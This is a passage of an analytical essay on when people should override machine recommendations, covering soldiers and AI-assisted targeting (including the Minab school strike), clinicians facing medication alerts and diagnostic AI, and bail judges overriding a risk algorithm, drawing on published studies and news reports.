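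The narrow test therefore depends partly on what each person knows. It also protects discipline, because an army in which everyone reviewed every order could hardly fight. Suppose five people handle each strike and their errors are independent. If each would wrongly refuse 2% of lawful orders, nearly one lawful strike in ten would be blocked. But if each would recognize half of all criminal orders, only about 3% would get past all five. If they all left the matter to a lawyer who recognized 80%, then 20% would get through. The figures are invented, but they show that leaving legality to one expert prevents needless refusals and lets more criminal orders through.

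Nohle would widen the test by giving soldiers a legal right, enforceable in court, to refuse orders that they honestly and reasonably believe exceed the government's powers, including orders to fight an illegal war. Nohle answers the argument from discipline with psychological research showing that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to one another, and that people tend to obey too much rather than too little. This evidence is a good answer to the fear of mass disobedience, but the right would be less help to the pilot, who would have it and still not know who was in the farmhouse.

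### Lawyers and distance

Bassok thinks two developments have stopped the decision from depending on what the soldier sees. The first is distance, because people who kill from aircraft or by remote control see their victims on a screen, if at all. When Dan Halutz, then commander of Israel's air force, was asked in 2002 what a pilot feels when he drops a bomb on a crowded city, he said he felt "a little bump in the airplane's wing". He later said he had meant only the physical sensation.

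The other is legal clearance. Israeli military lawyers now review many strikes in advance, and Bassok argues that this leads everyone else to stop asking whether a strike is right. The intelligence officer supplies a location, the lawyer approves the plan, the squadron commander briefs the pilot and the pilot fires, so nobody feels responsible for the whole. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* describes a dispute over one strike. On May 9, 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the homes of three senior members of Islamic Jihad at night, killing them and ten civilians. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, wrote that a black flag flew over the order, because commanders hadn't denied knowing that about ten innocent people would die. Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, wrote that pilots don't know everything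 behind an order and may rely on the lawyers. He thought a pilot's conscience would recognize a true black flag without the pilot having to look for it.

Levi's experience in the briefing room casts doubt on Goren's confidence. If an order to shoot villagers seemed logical to Levi until he saw them, a pilot who never sees the people he is targeting may not feel that an order is wrong. But lawyers do stop some strikes, and Bassok doesn't show that armies with fewer lawyers kill fewer civilians. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a lawyer's approval is no substitute for continued attention from people later in the process.

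Soldiers sometimes refuse orders even when they are far from the victims. In January 2003, a day after an attack in Tel Aviv killed 23 Israelis, a junior intelligence officer was ordered to report when people were entering a certain building so that helicopters could strike it. The stated aim was to cause as many casualties as possible. The officer, who would never have seen the victims, judged the order manifestly unlawful and withheld the information, and the army cancelled the strike. The army then moved him to a desk job, and the head of his unit announced that only pilots and other combatants could refuse such orders. The officer recognized the wrong because he was told the objective, and he would have had nothing to object to if he had been asked only for a time and an address.

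### A score instead of a scene

Targeting software often gives its operators little more than that. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, describes a commander who receives a recommended target from an ally's system at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Neither has met the analysts who spent sixteen hours assembling the file.

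The recommendation "Strike this building, confidence 0.94" looks the same whether the building is a barracks or a school. Neither the ordinary person in the Calley test nor the decent person in the Kafr Qasim judgment would see anything wrong with it. If operators feel equally calm about lawful and unlawful targets, their calm isn't evidence of whether a target is lawful.

The score is a poor substitute. Even if the system correctly identified 94% of the targets with that score, it would be wrong about six in every hundred. A score for identifying a military target also doesn't measure how many civilians live nearby, or whether their deaths would be excessive in relation to the military gain, which the law requires a commander to consider.

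The number of targets makes checking even harder. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report that the Pentagon hopes to eventually generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing that many would take 25 people working without a break if they spent ninety seconds on each target, and 167 if they spent ten minutes. An army that bought the software to save time is unlikely to hire 167 reviewers.

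The defence of superior orders protects someone who obeys a person with the authority to command. A software recommendation isn't an order, so an officer who approves a strike can't use that defence by citing the recommendation. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that international law requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and the approving officer is probably one of them. If a general orders the officer to approve whatever the system recommends, that order is the one to examine for a black flag.

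### Gaza

Israel has used software to help select targets in Gaza, and the army acknowledges that a system called Lavender exists. How officers used it is in dispute. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers alleged that the system was wrong about one time in ten, and that reviewers spent around twenty seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. They also alleged that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

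The army called the figures "baseless in fact". According to The Cove, the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it helps human analysts but doesn't replace them. The army also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on the organization's research into four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza. The organization found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk to civilians. This finding supports concern about the tools' accuracy but doesn't show how long an officer spent on each name.

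An officer who believed the twenty-second account would have had two grounds for refusing. One is that twenty seconds is too short to find out whether a man is a militant. The other is the alleged allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Like the intelligence officer in 2003, the officer could have objected to that policy without knowing anything about a particular target.

### The school in Minab

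On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182. By late November the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its inquiry.

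American officials have confirmed that AI had a large role in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these officials said the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that the system had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours.

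Woodcock and Dorsey write that Grok, the xAI chatbot connected to Maven, generated 2,000 of the targets. But in a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon states only that Grok contributed to workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

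Officials have been less forthcoming about the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the strike was under investigation and that "we never target civilians", while the regional command declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us" (in a later report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But several news organizations have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces probably responsible. According to Just Security, missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war. Just Security also reports that the inquiry traced the error to outdated coding of the site in an intelligence database.

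Accounts of how that error survived come mostly from unnamed officials. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread because the relevant systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a CNN report that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". Woodcock and Dorsey quote a former defence intelligence analyst who said in a documentary that files had gone for years without the review that internal rules required every three to five years.

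People also disagree about how much the software was to blame. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the mistake. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both could be right, since software can recommend the wrong site when people give it old data. Woodcock and Dorsey think AI carried the old error into an operation faster than anyone was checking for it.

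On any of these accounts, the people approving the strike probably thought the target was part of a naval base. Semafor notes that reviewers without newer satellite pictures would have had little reason to doubt it. The order wouldn't have looked unlawful, so a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders couldn't have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, though, somebody could have saved it by acting on an alert.

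Software can also help. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that such platforms can flag old data and prompt planners to get newer images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the regional command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. But there is little sign so far of an overall benefit. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The software may not have caused the rise in deaths, since armies may adopt such tools when they are bombing more.

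### What Petrov doubted

The best-known refusal to trust a military warning system also rested on a judgment about facts. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

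Petrov's job was to report whether an attack was under way. Nobody had ordered him to launch anything, though people often remember him as the man who refused to start a nuclear war. He doubted that the attack was real because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had a gut feeling and had put the odds of an attack at about even.

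Petrov therefore overrode the system, but not for moral reasons. A moral override would have meant believing the missiles were real and still refusing to help his country retaliate, on the grounds that killing millions of Americans would save nobody. Some people would admire that more, but Petrov's story doesn't show that he would have done it. It shows the value of knowing what a real attack would look like and having a second source to check against the first.

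A bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026 would require something similar in targeting. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This helps only if the second source is independent. An officer who checked the school in Minab against the database that supplied the target would have found no discrepancy.

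### An experiment with cadets

Many critics expect soldiers to follow software too readily because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether software changes soldiers' decisions at all. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the cadet could click a mouse to shoot, but the rules of engagement allowed this only after "positive identification" of hostile intent.

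In one set of clips, the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and carried a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, which were sometimes wrong. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. If the estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that cadets in the first set decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. In blurrier footage, the figures were 82% and 14%. The cadets apparently shot most of the people carrying cameras.

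This counts against the assumption that soldiers always follow the machine, but it doesn't prove that labels have no effect. The margin of error for the first set's clearer footage is wide enough that correct labels could have raised a 50% chance of a right decision to about 60%. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

More importantly, the cadets could see the stranger. The labels named objects already on the screen and didn't recommend shooting anyone. An officer reviewing a list of coordinates has no view of the scene to trust over the list, so we can infer little from the result about what that officer would do. It does suggest that seeing a person isn't enough to prevent a wrongful killing. Bassok hopes soldiers will notice what lawyers miss, but that depends on what the soldiers expect to see.

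### Approval without judgment

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that keeping a person in the process is not enough. Villar distinguishes control, meaning that nothing fires without a person's command, from judgment, meaning that the person works out whether this target is lawful in these circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes part in fighting loses legal protection only while doing so, so an officer has to know what the person is doing and when. Software that finds people whose data resemble a militant's gives the officer a target without that context. The officer can approve or reject it, but in Villar's view approving it is not the assessment the law requires.

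Villar accepts that software can support judgment if it gathers and displays information and leaves people to decide who is a lawful target. The objection therefore depends on how officers use a system. An officer given a target the system has already selected could still assess it properly with an hour and access to the underlying images, but ten seconds would be too little time even for an officer given the raw images.

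Long before AI, pilots approved nothing and knew little. Bassok even compares soldiers with autonomous weapons, because an order is supposed to replace their own reasons for acting, as Raz thought an authority's decision should. But somebody used to assemble each target by hand and had time to notice a new wall or a playground. If software takes over the assembly, the approving officer may be the first person to consider the target.

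Some American lawmakers and campaigners have taken up this concern. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The advocacy group ARI wants the law to guarantee operators enough time and information to exercise real judgment. A House draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines both for systems that recommend targets and for weapons that fire by themselves (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

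An operator can't wait for those rules, but the existing duty to verify targets gives some grounds for refusing. Human Rights Watch argues that an army may not choose a fast method and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipped checks. If that is right, a lack of time to verify a target is a reason to hold the strike when waiting is feasible.

The risk of waiting depends on the target. A rocket launcher may fire and disappear within minutes, and Israel's army once aimed to hit launchers within one minute of detecting them, which leaves an operator no time for judgment. The building in Minab could not move. Delaying that strike by a day might have lost the chance to surprise the base next door, but a current satellite picture would have shown the new walls and the school's separate entrance.

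## How often are clinicians right to override?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an officer was right to reject a target. Overrides in hospitals are easier to study because hospital computers log the warnings that clinicians dismiss, and researchers can compare each warning with the patient's chart. But the logs seldom show whether a clinician's reason was moral.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. If it finds a conflict, it displays an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. The alert only warns against the doctor's choice, whereas an optimizer ranks the options.

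*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides. Researchers typically wrote criteria for when overriding each kind of alert was appropriate, based on guidelines and clinical experience, and reviewers applied them to the charts. Overriding a penicillin allergy alert, for example, might count as appropriate if the patient had since taken penicillin without a reaction. Where studies measured agreement between reviewers, it was high, at 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria themselves could have been bad.

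Two large studies in the review, both led by the anaesthetist Karen Nanji, examined alerts from 2009 to 2012. Clinicians treating outpatients overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. In a 793-bed hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate.

These averages combine very different kinds of alert. In the hospital study, reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate when the alert warned that the patient was already receiving a similar drug, which often happens when a doctor is switching from one medicine to another. They judged only 2% appropriate when the alert recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

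Kidney alerts vary in quality. Poly and colleagues include a later study of six intensive care units in Boston, in which reviewers judged 87.5% of kidney alert overrides appropriate. The hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial system, and the number of alerts had risen about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned potassium or magnesium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Whether clinicians are right to override an alert therefore depends heavily on how good the alert is.

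The reviewers' judgments did have some connection with harm. In the same intensive care units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. But only 4 of the 56 injuries were definitely due to the drug. Most of the others were changes in heart rhythm or mental state that the patient's illness could also have caused.

In these studies, reviewers also examined only the alerts that clinicians overrode, not the ones they accepted. They therefore didn't count it as an error when a doctor withheld a useful drug because of a needless warning. Without those cases, the figures can't show whether clinicians would do better by overriding more often or less often.

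### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts may start ignoring all of them, which is called *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss the occasional alert that could prevent harm. In some studies, clinicians override more than 90% of alerts.

Fatigue makes the percentage of appropriate overrides hard to interpret. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts are needless. A doctor who dismisses all 1,000 without reading them will be right 90% of the time but miss all 100 real dangers. The 98% figure for duplicate drugs may likewise reflect the quality of the alerts more than the clinicians' judgment.

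A clinician who overrides often isn't necessarily careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode them most. Reviewers judged 68% appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Specialties may also differ in how often they override because their patients differ. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts and rheumatologists 57%. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and only about 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists treat many people who have used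 these drugs for years, so they may have had better reasons to override.

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. At the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Some of this difference is probably due to how serious the problems were, since the hospital had downgraded certain kinds of alert to reminders. Even when clinicians comply, patients may not benefit. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a US government summary of Nanji's hospital study, medication alerts may improve adherence to recommended treatment but had yet to improve clinical outcomes.

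### Rejecting good advice

Studies of AI diagnosis can count how often clinicians wrongly reject the AI's answer and how often they wrongly accept it, because the AI gives its own answer and researchers already know the right one. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again after seeing the answers of an AI that was right about 95 of them.

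In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians then accepted the AI's answer 395 times and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 31.7%. Junior trainees were right in 8 of their 48 rejections, and professors in 11 of their 26.

The clinicians could still partly tell good advice from bad. The AI was wrong in 4% of the cases where they accepted its answer and in at least 32% of those where they rejected it. But if they had accepted its answer every time, they would have been right in at least 434 of the 499 cases instead of 412.

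That comparison treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad. At the 20% override threshold used for the ventilator case, a 32% chance that the AI was wrong would have justified rejecting its answer.

The design may also have made the AI look better than it is. The researchers used only images on which two experts had agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases, and the clinicians always worked without the AI first, so some of their improvement may have come from experience. In 33 readings, a clinician switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's answer matched the original. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation over three months rather than to the AI.

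The second study concerns Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 doctors look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos, with and without AI. The table covers the 1,034 decisions the doctors made with AI.

| | Doctor's decision right | Doctor's decision wrong |
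|---|---|---|
| AI right | 715 | 165 |
| AI wrong | 55 | 99 |

The doctors went against correct advice 165 times, or in 16% of all decisions, and against wrong advice 55 times, so only a quarter of their overrides were right. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. But blind trust would also have lost the 55 correct overrides, so the net gain would have been 110 decisions, or about 11%.

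When Roser and colleagues asked the doctors why they had disregarded the AI's advice, many could say only that it "did not feel right". This resembles an operator's unexplained revulsion, except that here researchers could check the answers. The doctors went against 36% of the wrong advice and 19% of the right advice. Their disagreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which makes it weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Nobody has a comparable figure for moral revulsion.

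Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI without openly rejecting its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* identifies the model as GPT-4 and cites more recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they are also trained to use it. Newer models are much more accurate, so clinicians who overrule them on tasks like these are probably right less often than these studies suggest.

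### Automation bias

A clinician who never overrode an AI would avoid these mistakes but repeat all of the AI's. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at available evidence against the system, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. Suppose B's chart contains a note that he has refused ventilation. A doctor shows the weak form if she moves the ventilator without reading the chart, and the strong form if she reads the note but moves the ventilator anyway, assuming that the software must know better.

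The bias can also lead people to do nothing when they should act. A pilot may fail to correct a drift in altitude because the autopilot gives no warning, even though the altimeter shows it. Similarly, a doctor who relies on software to flag objectionable treatment plans may stop looking for them.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist recommended shutting down the other engine. Three-quarters of the pilots followed this recommendation, though their instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

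Radiologists showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Radiologists who worked with a real system for months might learn when to doubt it, or might trust it more because it was usually right.

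Experience seems to help doctors resist bad advice, but it doesn't guarantee that they will recognize good advice. The most experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions. The professors of ear medicine resisted the AI more often than the trainees did, but they were wrong most of the times they rejected its advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without advice. It adds that explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial that found automation bias in physicians who used a language model for diagnosis.

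Results from real clinics may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help and others worked without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, which suggests that the physicians with the chatbot weren't copying its assessments. But the notes would also have looked alike if those physicians had ignored the chatbot.

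### Asking for another test

Most of these experiments required an answer on the spot, but in practice clinicians who disagree with an AI can often check further before deciding. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British heart specialists what they would do if an AI contradicted their diagnosis. The specialists typically said they would order more tests, look at the data again or ask a colleague before deciding.

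The specialists also said they would need to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. Taken literally, this means they consider wrongly overriding it about twice as bad as wrongly following it. The Barrett's doctors were right in only a quarter of their overrides, far below that standard, although they may have been overconfident. The specialists were predicting their own behavior, so their actual threshold might be lower.

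Mahdavi and colleagues also compared an AI's reading of heart scans with the cardiologist's. The two disagreed about 113 of the 625 patients for whom both gave a clear result, and more often when the patient had diabetes, high blood pressure or known heart disease. The specialists in the survey thought such conflicts arose mainly because AI systems couldn't take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. If they are right, clinicians should be more willing to override when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The comparison can't confirm this, because it didn't establish whether the AI or the cardiologist was right when they disagreed.

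### Overrides that aren't about accuracy

A clinician can also accept an AI's forecast and still reject its recommendation. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch heart doctors and 20 patients about an algorithm that identifies people who probably don't need a heart scan. Four of the doctors stressed that they should accommodate patients' needs, even if that meant ordering an extra test to calm someone's fears. A reviewer who asked only whether the scan was medically necessary would count this as a mistaken override. The doctor might answer that the forecast was good but the scan was for the patient's peace of mind.

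Two of the doctors and three of the patients thought doctors should be allowed to overrule the algorithm based on intuition. Drogt and colleagues warn that such intuitions may contain prejudices about which patients get heart disease. Several of the women they interviewed had had heart symptoms that doctors failed to recognize. An override made out of concern for a patient and one made out of prejudice may look the same in the hospital's records.

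### Moral distress among nurses

In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues looked for a connection between overrides and moral distress. In early 2025 they surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The hospital was introducing software that estimated patients' risk of deterioration and reordered the nurses' task lists. The nurses read eight scenarios and rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation.

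Nurses who reported more alert fatigue or moral distress were more inclined to override. Other factors being equal, a nurse one standard deviation above average in alert fatigue scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the override scale. For moral distress, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. But even the most fatigued group averaged only 18.9 on a scale from 8 to 40, so most of them weren't eager to override.

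Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and the intention to override. This indirect link was weaker among nurses who felt safe raising concerns with their team. Perhaps nurses who can object openly have less need to dismiss recommendations on their own. But Clej and colleagues measured everything at the same time, so they can't tell whether distress makes nurses want to override or disagreeing with the software makes them distressed.

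The survey covered one hospital and measured the nurses' intentions, not their actions. Only 47 of them had received any training on the AI tools, so many may have been expressing a general attitude to AI.

The questions also didn't separate moral objections from factual ones. One item about moral distress was whether nurses felt pressured to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their "clinical judgment". A nurse who thought the software was wrong about a patient's risk could agree without having a moral objection. One of the override scenarios described a stable patient whom the software had labelled high-risk, which is a dispute about facts. The survey therefore links moral distress to overriding in general, but doesn't show that nurses override because they find a recommendation morally wrong.

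### The triage simulations

The triage simulations that Butler and colleagues observed in Washington state came closer to a moral conflict. The teams found it hard to follow the rule that only a patient's chance of surviving to discharge counted. Clinicians were used to asking what kind of life a patient would have afterwards and whether the patient would want it. One physician thought a stroke patient had a grim future but had to set that aside because the patient could survive.

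Some participants felt the task violated their duties as clinicians. An ethicist who was also a nurse objected to making life-and-death decisions with only the information somebody else chose to provide. Others thought they should follow rules they partly disagreed with, so that every patient would get the same treatment.

As the teams practised, they worked faster, discussed patients more abstractly and made less effort to imagine the details missing from the file. One emergency physician described the later decisions as "clearer, but also colder", and some participants worried about becoming robotic. Yet the same physician recalled that early discussions had relied on anecdotes, such as knowing a healthy 80-year-old, and that these had mostly disappeared by the end. An 80-year-old's chance of a ventilator shouldn't depend on whether someone on the team knows a healthy person of that age.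 The teams may have lost both some compassion and some bias, but we can't tell from the interviews how much of each.

Butler and colleagues studied what the participants experienced and did not score their decisions, so their study can't show how often the teams were right to depart from the rule. Even a study that scored the decisions would probably have missed the moral overrides, because the teams recorded them as prognoses. A researcher who compared those prognoses with the patients' survival would have classed any error as poor forecasting.

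### What a study of moral overrides would have to measure

Studies of alerts and AI diagnosis assess overrides against a clinical standard, and few record overrides that clinicians made because the advice seemed morally wrong. Standard menus of override reasons barely allow for moral objections. Poly and colleagues collected reasons such as "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before", with "other" for anything else. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who thought it wrong to push another drug on an exhausted patient would probably have chosen "will discuss with patient", which would have left the moral objection unrecorded.

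Clinical standards sometimes include a moral judgment. In the Boston intensive care study, reviewers counted an override as appropriate if a dying patient was receiving a reasonable dose of the drug for comfort. Everyone involved could accept that comfort mattered more than the usual precautions, but there is no such agreement about taking a ventilator from a patient like A.

To identify moral overrides, researchers would have to ask operators whether they would still object if every figure in the recommendation were correct. They would have to ask before the outcome was known, since a doctor whose patient died might remember the objection differently. They would also have to ask about recommendations that operators followed. Without the cases in which operators felt revulsion but didn't override, researchers couldn't estimate a likelihood ratio.

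Deciding which recommendations were morally mistaken would be harder. The reviewers should hold different moral views, and the researchers should report each group's verdicts separately. Suppose doctors refuse 40 ventilator transfers on moral grounds. Reviewers who care only about life-years might approve 4 of the refusals, while reviewers who think it gravely wrong to take a ventilator from someone using it might approve 36. Averaging these results to report that half the refusals were right would describe neither group's opinion. If the reviewers agreed almost perfectly, as they do in studies of medication alerts, the researchers should check whether they had recruited only people who thought alike.

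The study would also have to follow everyone the decision affected. A medication override mostly affects the patient taking the drug, so that patient's chart is usually enough. When a doctor refuses to disconnect A, researchers also need to know what happened to B, including whether he got another machine. They should record whether the doctor refused to take part, blocked the transfer or put it on hold, because B's chances differ in each case.

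Few hospitals would see enough real cases to measure how often doctors notice a mistaken recommendation. Even if 1,000 patients faced such a transfer and 5% of the recommendations were mistaken, researchers would have only 50 mistaken ones to study. Simulations could supply more cases and would let researchers change one detail at a time, such as which man arrived first or how many life-years the transfer would gain. But participants know that nobody will die, so their revulsion may be weaker than at A's bedside.

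## Do overrides by judges and child protection workers improve decisions?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will almost certainly keep him from going and is too rare an event for the formula to include.

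In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many broken-leg exceptions, and so do worse than if they had followed it. Nearly every case has some unusual detail, but even a relevant detail may not justify overriding the formula. Suppose a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time, and a certain detail doubles the chance of an error from 20% to 40%. Someone who reversed the prediction whenever they saw that detail would be right in 40% of those cases, while the formula would be right in 60%.

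People also rarely find out which of their overrides were mistaken. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

The same gap in the evidence makes bail decisions hard to study. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around it in a study of a large city in the eastern United States, where 62 judges decided 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as earlier arrests to estimate each defendant's risk of misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

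A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of those released would have committed misconduct if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the designers but followed the algorithm's ranking would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

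The 80% with the lowest scores would include some people the judge had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would behave. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group had been released.

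On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

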